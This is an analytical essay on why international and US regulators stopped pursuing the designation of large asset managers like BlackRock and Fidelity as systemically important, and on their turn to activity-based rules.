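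In weeks of unusually large withdrawals, annualised returns on bonds were about five percentage points lower, which is only about a tenth of a percentage point over the week. The effect was larger when investors were nervous, but the study found no sign that the effect had grown over time. The study could not rule out that bad news was driving both the withdrawals and the lower returns.

#### Why investors might run

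A fund's pricing rules can give investors a reason to leave early. The IMF study used the example of an American mutual fund with $100 million that has to sell $15 million of assets to repay departing investors. If selling costs 0.1%, the bill is $15,000. Under the American rules of the time, the fund paid this bill, so in practice the cost fell on the investors who stayed. Nobody would rush to avoid such a small charge. But if the market dried up and selling cost 5%, the bill would be $750,000, or almost 0.9% of what the remaining investors owned, and they could avoid it by leaving first.

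The evidence that investors behave this way was mixed in 2015. Oura and colleagues found that investors in American share funds reacted more strongly to a market fall if the fund held shares that were hard to sell. They had expected the pattern to be stronger in bond funds but did not find it there. They suggested that the riskier bond funds might be protecting themselves by keeping more cash.

Itay Goldstein, Hao Jiang and David Ng found stronger evidence in a 2017 paper on American corporate bond funds. Investors in these funds responded more to bad performance than to good, while investors in share funds did the opposite. Withdrawals after bad performance were also larger when a fund's bonds were hard to sell and when the whole market was short of buyers. This is what one would expect if investors feared being the last to leave.

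The claim that withdrawals are too small to matter is therefore reasonable for the largest share markets but doubtful for markets with few buyers. BlackRock reasonably answered that the largest American fund investing in bank loans, which are slow to sell, had about $16 billion, well below any of the FSB's thresholds, and that the largest emerging market debt funds were also too small. The thresholds would have picked out giant funds in markets that could absorb their sales and, unless national authorities added them, missed smaller funds in markets that could not.

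### More capital would not help

An ordinary fund has no depositors who need capital to protect them, because its investors already bear the losses. Extra capital at the management company would not help much either. If clients demanded $400 billion from BlackRock's funds, the funds would have to raise the cash whether BlackRock itself had $10 billion of capital or $40 billion.

Haldane agreed that capital might be the wrong tool for firms with so little debt. He thought it might be better to require funds to hold more assets that are easy to sell, or to restrict withdrawals. *ICI Response to Bank of England Haldane Speech on Asset Management* (McNamee, 2014) reported that Paul Schott Stevens, president of the Investment Company Institute, which represents American funds, welcomed the view that capital requirements were inappropriate. But Stevens said the issues Haldane raised were "simply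 not recognizable" in American mutual funds.

This is probably the industry's strongest point, but it is an argument only against requiring managers to hold more capital. The FSB had not proposed any remedy, and designation could have meant something quite different. Money and Banking suggested that a central bank might someday have to lend to a group of funds under the same manager that were solvent but short of cash. The central bank would need to know the manager well before lending, which would be a reason to supervise the manager in advance.

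### The money would go to a rival

BlackRock expected investors to respond to designation either by moving money into a designated fund, making it even larger, or by moving money out of it and into similar funds that had not been designated. Either way, the same investors would own much the same assets and the overall risk would not fall.

Large investors could also have avoided the costs of designation by leaving funds and managing more of their own money, because the FSB planned to exempt pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. BlackRock cited estimates that owners such as pension funds managed between 60% and 75% of the world's financial assets themselves.

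Whether this would matter depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose one fund owns 30% of the bonds in a small market, and half its investors move to five competitors because it is designated. The move would reduce the danger that a computer failure or scandal at that fund would force it to sell everything, but would barely affect the danger that all investors in such bonds would panic together.

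### What funds do together

The same distinction applies to the evidence on fund flows. The FSB admitted that almost all of it measures funds' "aggregate contribution to market movements". Designation would apply to individual funds, and the FSB asked for examples of conditions in which one fund might have such an effect by itself.

Oura and colleagues came closer to an answer by studying the weekly returns of about 1,500 individual mutual funds from 2000 to 2014. The sample was the 100 largest funds in each of five types of investment in each of three regions. They estimated how badly the financial system might do when a given fund was having one of its worst weeks, and compared this with when the fund was having a normal week. If the system's likely loss in a bad week was 4% when the fund was doing normally and 6% when it was in distress, the fund's contribution would be two percentage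 points.

A fund's investments affected its contribution to systemic risk more than its size did. Larger funds contributed somewhat more, though the statistical evidence for this was weak, and the size of the management company made almost no difference. BlackRock quoted this finding in its letter.

But the study did not show that size is harmless, and it explicitly left open whether any manager should be designated. The measure cannot distinguish a fund that causes trouble from one that just loses value when everyone else does. A fund that owns emerging market shares will do badly whenever emerging markets do, even if it never sells anything.

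The study also found that during the 2008 crisis, the bonds of American companies fell further if their five largest mutual fund holders owned a bigger share of them. The same was true of emerging market bonds, but not advanced economy bonds, in 2013, when the US Federal Reserve suggested it might reduce its support for the economy. This is better evidence that large individual holders matter, although it still concerns the combined holdings of five funds, not the failure of one.

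#### Does this rule out designation?

BlackRock went too far in concluding from the FSB's admission that the problem lay with types of fund and that only rules for a whole type could fix it. Very few large funds have collapsed, so researchers have had little chance to measure the effects. The main example, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, supports designating funds with very large debts.

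For ordinary funds, though, the gap in the evidence is a serious problem. An authority that imposes extra duties on a fund because its failure would cause harm should be able to show roughly how that harm would happen, and nobody had shown this for a large fund with little debt.

Designation could instead be based on the harm a manager could cause without failing. Haldane thought the more likely danger was that managers would behave alike, because they are judged against the same benchmarks and follow similar rules. If fifty funds each own 1% of a market and all sell at once, designating any one of them makes little sense. But if one manager's funds own 30% of the market and follow the same research, its decision to sell could cause a crash even while the manager and all of its funds are healthy. The FSB's definition would not cover this because no firm or fund has failed.

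BlackRock said that it had well over 100 independent investment teams and that no person or committee made decisions for all of them. Regulators could check that, and their findings might differ from one manager to another. A method based on this kind of influence would need to measure how much of each market is under common control and how often the manager's funds trade in the same direction. It would designate managers because they are dominant, so the evidence against designating them because they might fail would not count against it.

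An article on VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy, suggests another way to decide whether a fund is adding to the danger. Imagine that its investors had owned the same assets directly. If they would have behaved just as dangerously, regulators should be concerned with the investors. If they would have behaved more safely, there may be a case for treating the manager as systemic. (The article accidentally swaps "yes" and "no" when it explains the test, but the examples make the meaning clear.)

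An investor who is worried about one risky bond can sell that bond if she owns it directly. If she owns it through a fund and asks for her money back, the fund may sell a little of everything it holds, spreading the selling pressure to assets she was not worried about. Comparing funds with direct ownership helps show whether funds cause harm that their investors would not cause on their own. But this example applies to thousands of funds, so it doesn't help much in choosing which ones to designate.

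### Which comes first, the firm or the remedy?

BlackRock also objected to the order of the FSB's work. It said regulators could not sensibly decide how to identify systemic firms before they knew what risk they wanted to reduce and what they would do about it. Deciding how to identify firms first, it argued, was "putting the cart before the horse" and would lead regulators to designate harmless firms and miss dangerous ones. The VoxEU article makes the same objection and warns that regulators who did not know what designation was for might simply borrow remedies from banking.

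The objection is partly right, because a threshold of $1 trillion under management is a poor way to find the funds or firms that a particular remedy should cover. To make funds hold more cash, regulators should look for funds whose assets are slow to sell, including quite small ones, while to make sure that a pricing service survives its owner's bankruptcy, they should look for firms whose prices many others use.

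The FSB wanted to fit designated firms' duties to their risks. This suggests a reasonable reply, which is that a regulator may not know those risks until it has studied some firms closely. An investigation that began with concerns about withdrawals might find that the real problem was a guarantee. In that case, identifying the firm would help the regulator choose the remedy.

But the FSB's timetable did not allow for this, because the duties were to be written before the first assessment. No firm would have been designated before the duties were known, which answers the most alarming version of the objection. But the people writing the duties would have had no completed assessment to learn from. The FSB could have avoided this problem by first studying a few large managers in confidence, without designating them, and using the results to write both the method and the duties.

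## Who resisted designation and why it stalled

In the autumn of 2013, American officials privately began studying two large asset managers, BlackRock and Fidelity. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) never designated either. In July 2014 it shifted its focus to products and activities across the industry, and the international plan stalled a year later.

The fund industry lobbied hard against designation throughout. Its own regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sided with it, and the evidence for designating managers was thin. Researchers disagree about how much each of these factors mattered.

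### The report that started the argument

Before deciding whether to designate any manager, the FSOC asked the Office of Financial Research, a research unit within the US Treasury, to study the industry. The Office's *Asset Management and Financial Stability* (2013) describes four weaknesses: managers seeking higher returns may crowd into the same assets, investors may all ask for their money back at once, funds may have too much leverage, and a large management company may itself get into trouble.

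On the last point, the Office argued that clients might leave a troubled manager when no competitor would take over its most complicated portfolios. During the 2008 crisis, clients pulled money out of the asset management arms of Bear Stearns, Wachovia and Lehman Brothers as trouble spread through those groups. As an example of leverage in funds for ordinary savers, the Office cited two Oppenheimer bond funds that lost roughly 80% and 36% of their value in 2008, mainly on derivatives tied to commercial mortgages. Their manager had to support one of them when it could not meet its margin calls.

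But the Office accepted several points that the industry would soon use against designation. It wrote that managers act mainly as agents and that clients bear the losses. It acknowledged large gaps in the data, especially on separate accounts, or portfolios run for a single client. These accounts held at least two-fifths of the money that American firms managed, and the firms did not have to report on them publicly. The Office also proposed analysing the industry by starting with its activities. It left money market funds and hedge funds, which had caused the most alarm in 2008 and 1998 respectively, largely to other studies.

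The SEC objected before the report came out. Its staff and commissioners disagreed with many of the findings, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock to Pimco Lobby Slows U.S. Move Toward Funds Oversight*, which relies partly on unnamed sources. In late September 2013 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told the FSOC that her agency wanted to seek public comment on the report, which the FSOC had not planned to do. When the SEC went ahead, Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew, who chaired the FSOC, called White to complain, and she apologised for getting ahead of the process.

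The comments were mostly hostile. BlackRock, Fidelity and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, all criticised the report. *Office of Financial Research Study Titled "Asset Management and Financial Stability"* (Peirce and Greene 2013), written for the Mercatus Center, a think tank, praised the SEC for inviting comments when the Office had not. Even Better Markets, which campaigns for tighter financial rules, found "glaring deficiencies" in the report. Such criticism reflects badly on the report but not necessarily on designation, which Better Markets' president still thought suitable for some managers two years later.

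### A council where four votes could block

The FSOC discussed asset managers on 31 October 2013 and agreed to review BlackRock and Fidelity, two people with knowledge of the meeting said in Financial Planning's *BlackRock, Fidelity Face Initial Risk Study by U.S. Regulators*. The council took no formal action against the firms and kept their names private, as its policy required until a final decision.

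After a three-stage review, the FSOC could vote to propose a designation, which the company could then contest at a private hearing, according to a briefing by Americans for Financial Reform (2014), an advocacy group that favours stricter regulation. Designation needed a two-thirds vote, which meant at least seven of the FSOC's ten voting members, including the Treasury Secretary. Any four members, or the Treasury Secretary alone, could therefore block it.

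Each member had one vote, so the vote of the regulator of America's credit unions counted as much as the Federal Reserve's. When the FSOC designated the insurer Prudential Financial in 2013, seven members voted in favour, the minimum needed, while two voted against and one abstained.

The law gave the FSOC two grounds for designating a company, according to *FSOC's SIFI Designation Process for Nonbank Financial Companies*, a briefing from American Action Forum, a think tank critical of designation. The FSOC could find that the company's financial distress would threaten the country's financial stability, or that the company's size, connections or mix of activities could do so. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in November 2014 that the FSOC had used only the first.

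This approach was poorly suited to asset managers, which might disrupt a market without failing. The FSOC could have made that argument under the second ground. If it had relied on distress instead, it would have been arguing the point on which the industry's case was strongest.

### The campaign against designation

Asset managers began lobbying almost as soon as Congress created the FSOC in 2010. BlackRock and Fidelity met with the Federal Reserve late that year. People briefed on the strategy told Bloomberg that the industry also urged the SEC to tighten its rules for money market funds, hoping that narrow rules would prevent broader ones. The plan backfired in 2012, when the SEC's commissioners could not agree and left the matter to the FSOC.

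After the 2013 report, BlackRock set out to meet representatives of every voting member of the FSOC. That October, its vice chairman, Barbara Novick, visited Debbie Matz, the head of the credit union regulator, at the agency's offices in Virginia. Novick returned six weeks later to see the agency's chief economist. PIMCO's general counsel also visited the agency in November. Novick said that FSOC members often knew more about banks than about investment firms, and that many of her meetings were "truly educational and less advocacy". Vanguard publicly made the same case against designation as BlackRock.

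In December 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* published a letter from 16 former regulators, who argued that the government should not regulate asset managers as if they were banks. People briefed on the letter told Bloomberg that Paul Atkins, a former SEC commissioner and one of the signatories, had organised it. His consulting firm's clients included Fidelity and the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the funds' trade association. Atkins said the letter had nothing to do with his consulting work.

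#### Congress

In early 2014, committees in both houses of Congress summoned Richard Berner, the head of the Office of Financial Research. Representatives of BlackRock, Fidelity and the ICI briefed aides from both parties beforehand. At the House hearing, its Republican chairman, Patrick McHenry, said the office's report showed "a fundamental lack of understanding" of the industry. Berner replied that his office had written it to inform the FSOC and had not meant to single out any firm.

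Members of both parties questioned whether designation was necessary. By June the Senate had passed a bill to exempt designated non-banks from bank capital standards, according to Financial Planning's *SEC Fights Back Against Asset Manager 'SIFI' Label*, but the House had not yet acted on it. The bill would still have let the FSOC designate asset managers, but it would have removed the consequence the managers had complained about most.

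The pressure seems to have had some effect. Two people familiar with the process told Bloomberg that after the uproar the FSOC slowed its work on asset managers and began to study Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, instead.

#### The SEC

White told the Senate Banking Committee in February 2014 that the SEC and the Office of Financial Research had "agreed to disagree" on some points. In May, Mary Miller, a senior Treasury official, said she was a little surprised by the industry's "overreaction". A few days later White assured an ICI conference that its members were not overreacting. She said the SEC had the expertise to oversee capital markets, while most other FSOC members were banking regulators.

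Two other SEC commissioners, the Democrat Luis Aguilar and the Republican Daniel Gallagher, complained that they had no say in designation because only the SEC's chair sat on the FSOC. Gallagher later gave a speech called "Bank Regulators at the Gates".

The insurers that the FSOC had designated had no comparable defender because the United States had no federal insurance regulator. Roy Woodall, an FSOC member with insurance expertise, voted against designating Prudential, but he did not run an agency that could offer to write its own rules instead. White could make that offer, and by early 2014 she had told her staff to plan for closer oversight of large managers.

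Fund companies encouraged the SEC to take charge. American Banker's *How to Regulate Asset Managers* reported that Fidelity's general counsel told the FSOC that the SEC should lead the writing of any new rules for the industry. The industry was therefore not opposing all regulation, but it had a strong preference about which agency should do it.

### From Washington to IOSCO

On 31 July 2014, two months after holding a public conference on the industry, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) told its staff to carry out "a more focused analysis of industry-wide products and activities", according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting July 31, 2014* (2014). The council's minutes record that members had a discussion before giving this instruction, but they include no reason for it.

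The SEC had adopted new rules for money market funds eight days earlier, after a long delay, and the FSOC welcomed them at the same meeting. That October the SEC updated the FSOC on its own plans for managing risk at asset managers. Members who had doubted whether the SEC would act on financial stability may therefore have been more willing to let it try.

Weinberger (2014), in *Regulators Put Off Asset Manager SIFI Designations, For Now*, called the change a "temporary reprieve" for BlackRock and Fidelity. The FSOC had not formally ruled out designating them. But by the time the FSB and IOSCO published their second draft in March 2015, regulators in the United States, which had most of the likely candidates, had already turned their attention away from designation.

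The consultation on that draft closed on 29 May 2015 with 48 sets of comments, according to JD Supra's *Financial Services Quarterly Report*. Less than three weeks later, IOSCO announced that a review of activities and products should take precedence over further work on designation, which it would "reassess" afterwards. IOSCO's release and the ICI's response, Stevens (2015), *ICI Welcomes IOSCO's Call to Focus on Products and Activities*, are both dated 17 June, though some accounts date the announcement to 16 June.

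IOSCO's chairman, Greg Medcraft, explained the decision five days later in a Washington speech, *IOSCO and the international reform agenda for financial markets* (Medcraft, 2015). He wanted strong evidence of a problem before regulators considered solutions. He was not convinced that managers endangered stability just by being large, and he found the industry's recent comments on the question "compelling".

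The FSB's chairman, Mark Carney, was more guarded. Nelson (2015) pointed out in *IOSCO Wants to Know Asset Managers Better* that Carney issued a statement on asset management the day after IOSCO's announcement but did not mention the announcement. Medcraft said he had spoken to Carney, who "understood what we're saying". Six weeks after the announcement, the FSB postponed finishing the method.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Karen Petrou of Federal Financial Analytics thought this might be the first time since 2008 that the financial industry had defeated a major reform, according to American Banker's *Global Regulators Back Off Shadow Banking Rules*. Dennis Kelleher, president of Better Markets, saw no dramatic change because IOSCO had left both approaches open. Petrou's view has held up better, since the FSB has still not finished the method.

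### The court route

MetLife, an insurer, showed that a company could also fight designation in court. It argued that the FSOC's process was secretive and flawed, and a federal judge rescinded its designation in 2016, though the government appealed (Reuters, *U.S. regulators concerned about leverage in large hedge funds*, 2016). MetLife was one of only four companies that the FSOC had designated, according to Zaring (2017), a law professor who defended the FSOC's flexibility before Congress against a critical report by Republican staff. The ruling came too late to explain the decisions of July 2014 or June 2015. But the lawsuit was already under way when IOSCO made its announcement, and American Banker noted that the FSOC had designated no companies since the lawsuit began. A manager on the FSB's list would have had to bring a similar case against the national decision that put the designation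 into effect.

### Did the industry simply win?

Lobbying is the most obvious explanation, and there is direct evidence for it. Bloomberg's sources said lobbying was one reason the FSOC slowed down. The industry also chose its targets sensibly, since winning over a few little-known officials could have been enough to block a designation. In November 2015 Medcraft thanked an ICI executive for his "tireless advocacy", which Medcraft believed had contributed to the change in international policy. He also told the audience that IOSCO's efforts to push back had been "successful".

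But the speaker was thanking his hosts, so his account isn't the best evidence. Lobbying also doesn't explain why the industry won this time. Banks have plenty of lobbyists too, yet the FSB designated 29 banks in 2011. The fund companies had been lobbying since 2010 but hadn't kept themselves off the FSOC's agenda. In early 2014 Bloomberg calculated that they would be one vote short of blocking a designation even if they won over Matz, Woodall and White. Stephen Myrow, a former Treasury official, said that industry executives expected the FSOC to eventually designate a few big fund companies.

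Pressure is also hard to distinguish from persuasion. If Novick explained to Matz how a custodian protects clients' assets, and Matz became less worried as a result, the industry would have influenced a vote by giving her accurate information. Matz would not discuss the matter with Bloomberg, and there is no public record of whether the visits changed her mind.

### Did BlackRock change how regulators saw it?

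Macartney, Pape and Watson argue in *Shape-shifters, chameleons and recognitional politics* that BlackRock needed to influence what kind of firm its regulators thought it was, but did not need to control them. Their view of the firm would largely decide which of them supervised it. Macartney, Pape and Watson call this "recognitional politics".

They borrow the idea from James C. Scott, who studied how governments sort people into simple categories to manage them. Scott also described how hill peoples in Southeast Asia avoided government by being difficult to categorise. Macartney and his colleagues think BlackRock used similar tactics. It kept telling prudential regulators that it was not a bank, and later that it was not a "shadow bank", meaning a firm that does bank-like business outside the banking system. It presented itself to securities regulators as an unremarkable part of "market-based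 finance".

The three researchers read the more than 100 publications and 17 consultation responses that BlackRock produced from 2008 to 2018. BlackRock's commentary on the rules was more detailed than that of the regulators writing them. The Federal Reserve, the FSB, the FSOC, IOSCO and the SEC together published just over 40 policy papers on the subject.

This account explains some things that a simple story about lobbying leaves out. BlackRock often supported new rules, as long as they covered products and activities, and it wanted to stay under the SEC. Regulators also began to use language closer to BlackRock's. In 2016 the FSOC said that industry participants at its May 2014 conference had helped shape its approach. In 2017 the FSB stressed that managers, unlike banks, usually act as agents, and said that this helped stabilise the financial system.

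But the Office of Financial Research, in its 2013 report, and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, in a 2014 speech, had accepted much of this description before the campaign reached its height. Both still thought that large managers might be dangerous. It is therefore doubtful that prudential regulators first mistook BlackRock for a bank and then dropped designation once the company had corrected or confused them.

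The number of publications measures how hard BlackRock tried, but it is weak evidence of whether BlackRock succeeded. BlackRock may also have been right, in which case regulators who adopted its description may simply have learned something. Macartney and his colleagues accept that BlackRock reasonably denied being a bank, but they doubt that not being a bank made it safe, and they do not try to settle the question.

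### Did the regulators defeat each other?

In *Epistemic contestation and interagency conflict*, James and Quaglia put much less weight on the industry and argue that the plan failed because prudential and securities regulators understood risk differently. Many prudential regulators are economists, who study balance sheets and plan for the worst case. Securities regulators are more often lawyers, who check how firms behave and what they tell investors. One regulator told them that prudential officials see investment funds as "big and scary" and quote numbers without explaining them.

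In this account, the dispute began in Washington between the Federal Reserve and the SEC, then spread to the FSB, where central bankers had a majority, and IOSCO, where the SEC was powerful. One interviewee called the argument between the two international bodies an extension of the "tug of war in Washington".

This is the best explanation of IOSCO's behaviour. An industry campaign alone would not easily explain why a body of regulators helped write two drafts and then shelved the work within weeks of the second consultation closing. The same explanation fits the SEC's conduct in 2013, when its staff objected to the Office of Financial Research's findings before their publication.

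The international work began before the 2014 standoff to which James and Quaglia date the SEC's opposition. They write that the Federal Reserve and the FSOC took the issue to the FSB to get around that opposition, but G20 leaders had already asked for a method covering non-banks in 2011, and the FSB published its first draft in January 2014. American officials may still have used the international work to strengthen their position at home, as Gallagher alleged.

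The Federal Reserve was also less committed to designation than this account suggests. In early June 2015, about two weeks before IOSCO's announcement, Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo said that any further rules for the industry would "almost surely" apply to activities. At her 2021 confirmation hearing, Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2015, recalled that the FSOC had considered looking at managers' activities and indicated that she supported this. Hulse (2024) quoted her remarks in testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns against designation. If leading prudential regulators no longer wanted to designate managers, IOSCO did not have to overcome opposition from them.

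James and Quaglia interviewed 15 regulators and people from the industry between 2018 and 2020, all of whom worked in Brussels, Paris, London, Frankfurt or Rome. They also used speeches, official documents and press reports, but the lack of interviewees based in Washington is a serious gap for a theory about a dispute that began there.

Their reasons for discounting simpler motives are not entirely convincing either. They argue that if the SEC had only been protecting its territory, it would have tried to claim the new prudential powers for itself, and they found no sign of this. But an agency can also protect its territory by offering to do more of what it already does, which is roughly what White did. On the industry's influence, they mainly reject the idea that funds could get their way by threatening to pull their money out of markets. Lobbying is a different kind of power, and their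 own interviews suggest that it mattered. IOSCO regulators told them that the industry had sided with IOSCO and that together they had formed a "pincer movement" against the FSB.

### Was the case too weak?

Designation may also have stalled because its supporters could not show that it was needed for funds and managers with little debt. A weak case is a bigger obstacle when many people have to agree, and the FSOC needed seven votes while the FSB needed a consensus. Oliver Ireland, a former Federal Reserve lawyer, said in 2014 that the FSOC needed to build a stronger case to be credible.

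A weak case for designation would explain why Tarullo came to favour activity rules, even though he worked for a prudential regulator and worried about the largest funds. It would also explain why support faded in bodies with very different members.

It does not explain why the plan also stalled for hedge funds. Even BlackRock accepted that heavily indebted funds could be dangerous, and in April 2016 the FSOC was still concerned about leverage in large hedge funds. Regulators could have dropped the test for managers and finished the one for highly leveraged funds. Instead, IOSCO put other work ahead of designation for the whole of asset management, and the FSB delayed the entire method, including the parts on finance companies and securities brokers.

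Medcraft also set a standard of evidence that would have been very hard to meet. He wanted regulators to rely on what they saw in current markets, not on academic papers about what might have happened "in the distant past". Because the dangers are rare, most of the evidence was bound to be old or theoretical. Medcraft also said that withdrawals from funds had been small even in the depths of the crisis. This is wrong for money market funds, from which investors withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars in 2008 before the US government guaranteed them.

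The case for designation was also weak partly because regulators had gaps in their data. A detailed study of a few managers might have confirmed or allayed the FSOC's fears. The lack of evidence was a good reason not to designate anyone in 2014, but it was also a reason to finish the reviews of BlackRock and Fidelity.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Money market funds are a useful comparison because the industry and the SEC were also involved, but the danger was well documented. The SEC's commissioners failed to agree on new rules in 2012. The FSOC then proposed recommendations to the SEC, which adopted major reforms in 2014. Strong evidence seems to have overcome the resistance, though slowly. But these were rules for a type of product, the industry had partly wanted them, and nobody was trying to move the funds to another regulator.

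The FSOC did, however, designate three insurers, and a court later overturned one of those designations, so the FSOC did not always wait for a case that everyone accepted. It may have designated insurers because they had no federal regulator. But insurers also owe policyholders money and can fail in a way that asset managers seldom do, so the FSOC may have had a better case against them.

The case for designating ordinary managers such as BlackRock and Fidelity was weak, and the available evidence suggests that this was probably the main reason they were not designated. The case was better for heavily indebted funds, where opposition from securities regulators more likely explains the delay. Lobbying helped those regulators and probably slowed the FSOC, but there is little sign that it could have succeeded without them.

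The FSOC's confidential files on BlackRock and Fidelity would be the best evidence of why designation stalled. If its staff had concluded by early 2014 that neither company threatened the financial system, that would support the view that the case was weak. If staff had recommended designation and members had decided not to proceed, lobbying or the SEC's opposition would be a more likely explanation. Successive drafts of the FSOC's papers could show whether officials changed their description of the industry after reading BlackRock's description of it.

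The SEC's early comments on the 2013 report would help separate the regulators' own views from the industry's. SEC staff were probably reaching their own conclusions if they made objections that the fund companies had not yet raised. If they instead repeated what the companies had been telling them since 2010, the conflict between regulators was partly a result of industry lobbying.

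## The turn from firms to activities

When the Financial Stability Board (FSB) postponed its method for designating asset managers in July 2015, it decided that rules on activities would come first and that designation would cover only the risks those rules could not address. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) later adopted the same approach for all non-banks, dropped it, and in March 2026 proposed to bring it back. Whether it makes sense to put activities first depends largely on where the danger comes from.

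### When a rule on an activity is enough

Activity-based rules constrain one activity on its own. Borio and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, see a case for them when the activity can fail even if the firms that perform it survive. If the activity would fail because the firms did, regulators need entity-based rules.

Payments are a simple case. A regulator can require every payment company to have a backup system without asking whether the company also makes loans, because lending doesn't affect how good the backup needs to be.

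Liquidity mismatch and leverage each arise from a combination of activities. A regulator who looked only at how slowly a fund's bonds sell would have to treat a fund whose investors had agreed to wait a year for their money the same as one whose investors could leave tomorrow. Borio and colleagues therefore put entity-based rules at the core of financial stability regulation.

This alone is not an argument for designation, because an entity-based rule can apply to every fund. In these terms, the FSB was mainly choosing between rules for all funds and extra rules for a few.

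Activity rules may not be enough when one firm provides several services that could all stop together. Borio and colleagues would start with such rules for large technology companies that move into finance, but they expect them to be insufficient because one company's failure could disrupt many services. A very large asset manager could pose a similar problem if it ran thousands of funds, guaranteed share loans and sold risk-management software to its competitors. Each business might meet the standards for its own activity, but a cyberattack could still disrupt all three in the same week.

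A uniform rule may also be too weak for a firm that dominates an activity. If one company handles 40% of a country's payments and another handles 1%, a fault at the first does far more damage. Borio and colleagues argue that activity rules meant to protect the whole system should be stricter for dominant firms, although many people favour activity rules because they expect them to treat competitors alike. A regulator who took this advice would have to decide which firms were dominant, which is close to designating them.

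Uniform rules can even make a crisis worse. If every fund must hold a minimum share of its assets in cash, a fund that has just paid departing investors must sell other assets to rebuild its cash while prices are already falling. The rule protects each fund's investors but adds to the selling. A limit on withdrawals that took effect only when the whole market was in trouble would avoid some of that selling, and Borio and colleagues would class it as a true activity-based rule.

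### Designation for whatever was left

In July 2015, the Financial Stability Board announced that it would discuss the first findings of its study of activities that September and make any recommendations by spring 2016. It would then finish the method for asset managers, focusing on "residual entity-based sources of systemic risk" that market-wide activity policies could not effectively address.

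The turn to activities added to what an authority would have to prove before designating a manager. Under the March 2015 draft, it had to explain how the manager's failure could disrupt the world financial system. After July, it would also have had to show that the danger came from that particular firm and that no market-wide rule could deal with it. It is very hard to prove that no such rule could exist. If officials found that one manager had given dangerously large guarantees on share loans, for example, their colleagues could always propose a rule on guarantees for every manager.

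Even a crisis might not have settled the debate over designation. If a large fund had collapsed and disrupted markets after the activity rules came into force, supporters of designation would have said that the rules had failed, and opponents would have said that better rules would have worked. The FSB's wording favoured the opponents because it made the test whether activity policies *could* address the risk, not whether they had.

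Regulating activities first also delayed designation, because nobody could say which risks were left over until regulators had written the activity rules, countries had adopted them and a period of market stress had tested them. Slow progress on the rules would therefore delay designation further.

The FSB had a good reason to start with general rules for risks that many funds share, since most of the evidence concerned funds as a group. That reason was much weaker for a manager whose prices or software hundreds of other firms relied on, because the danger lay in their dependence on one company. Regulators could also use both approaches. Borio and colleagues give the example of limits on mortgages, which regulators can combine with capital requirements for banks so that each makes up for weaknesses in the other. The FSB could have continued with its method for designating firms while it studied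 activities.

The Financial Stability Board also delayed its tests for finance companies and securities brokers, although these had little to do with the study. It described the tests as "near-final", and most of the roughly 50 comments it had received were about asset management. It gave no separate reason for delaying them.

### The fourteen recommendations

The FSB (2017) published its final recommendations that January, after more than 50 organisations and individuals responded to a draft. Twelve of the fourteen recommendations deal with liquidity mismatch and leverage, one covers operational risk, and one covers securities lending.

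| Group | What the FSB wanted | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | More information about funds for regulators and investors, better management of liquidity by funds, and possible stress tests of the whole system | National authorities, with IOSCO to finish its part by the end of 2017 |
| Leverage | Better measurement and monitoring of leverage in funds | National authorities, with IOSCO to finish its measures by the end of 2018 |
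| Operational risk | Risk management at each manager to match the danger its activities pose to the financial system | National authorities |
| Securities lending | Attention to the guarantees that some managers give clients on share loans | National authorities |

None of this had legal force until countries wrote it into their own rules, and it was fairly modest. The leverage recommendations focused on measuring and monitoring leverage rather than setting a common limit. After the consultation, the FSB also stressed that system-wide stress tests, which estimate how funds and other investors would all behave in the same crisis, were still exploratory.

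The FSB accepted that funds that let investors withdraw on demand had generally not caused trouble in recent periods of stress. But these funds had grown, and more of them held assets that were slow to sell, so the FSB thought the risks might have increased.

The recommendation on operational risk comes closest to designation. To apply it properly, a national regulator would have to judge how much danger each manager posed and expect more of the riskiest. The postponed method called for much the same judgment, but an international group would have compared the results and the FSB would have published the names.

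IOSCO issued its liquidity recommendations in February 2018, soon after the deadline. The FSB (2019) still listed IOSCO's leverage measures as unfinished in its work programme for that year, and IOSCO did not publish them until December 2019, almost a year late.

Under IOSCO's leverage framework, regulators first use simple measures of exposure to set aside funds that are unlikely to threaten the financial system, then study the rest more closely. This is much like the method the FSB had postponed, which also began with a threshold and then judged funds case by case. The main difference is that under IOSCO's framework, a fund that looks dangerous does not go on an international list that brings extra duties, and its national regulator decides what to do.

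### How the residual method faded from view

In January 2017 the FSB repeated its plan to finish its method for designating asset managers, in almost the same words it had used in 2015. In February 2019 it described a vaguer plan, to assess whether there were "any residual sources of systemic risk" in non-bank finance that "existing policies" could not effectively address. It had dropped the term "entity-based" and no longer mentioned a designation method for asset managers.

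The new wording was broad enough to include designation, but the FSB could also have completed such an assessment without considering designation. The FSB set no date, and it seems to have intended the assessment for some time after 2019, once countries had implemented more of the 2017 recommendations. In October 2019 the FSB was still calling for more work to implement its asset management policies.

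The FSB also turned away from designating insurers, although it had already named some. In November 2017 it published no new list of systemic insurers for that year, but kept the existing measures in force for those on the 2016 list. In its statement, reproduced by the financial news service Mondo Visione, it welcomed work on an activity-based approach by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets global standards for insurance regulation. The FSB said this approach might significantly affect how it identified systemic insurers, and planned to review the position a year later.

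The change matched a shift in American policy. *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018), published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, noted that the FSB had acted a week after US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin endorsed regulating activities rather than designating firms. The insurance supervisors proposed their new framework in November 2018. The yearly list did not return, as the FSB's later announcements confirmed.

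The insurers on the 2016 list kept their extra duties while supervisors worked on an alternative. No asset manager had such duties, so the wait did not change the managers' position.

### Washington writes the order down

The FSOC had shifted its focus towards activities in 2014 without changing its formal policy. By October 2018 no non-bank companies were still designated, because the FSOC had released GE Capital, AIG and Prudential, and MetLife had won its case in court. In December 2019 the FSOC revised its designation guidance to put activities before individual firms.

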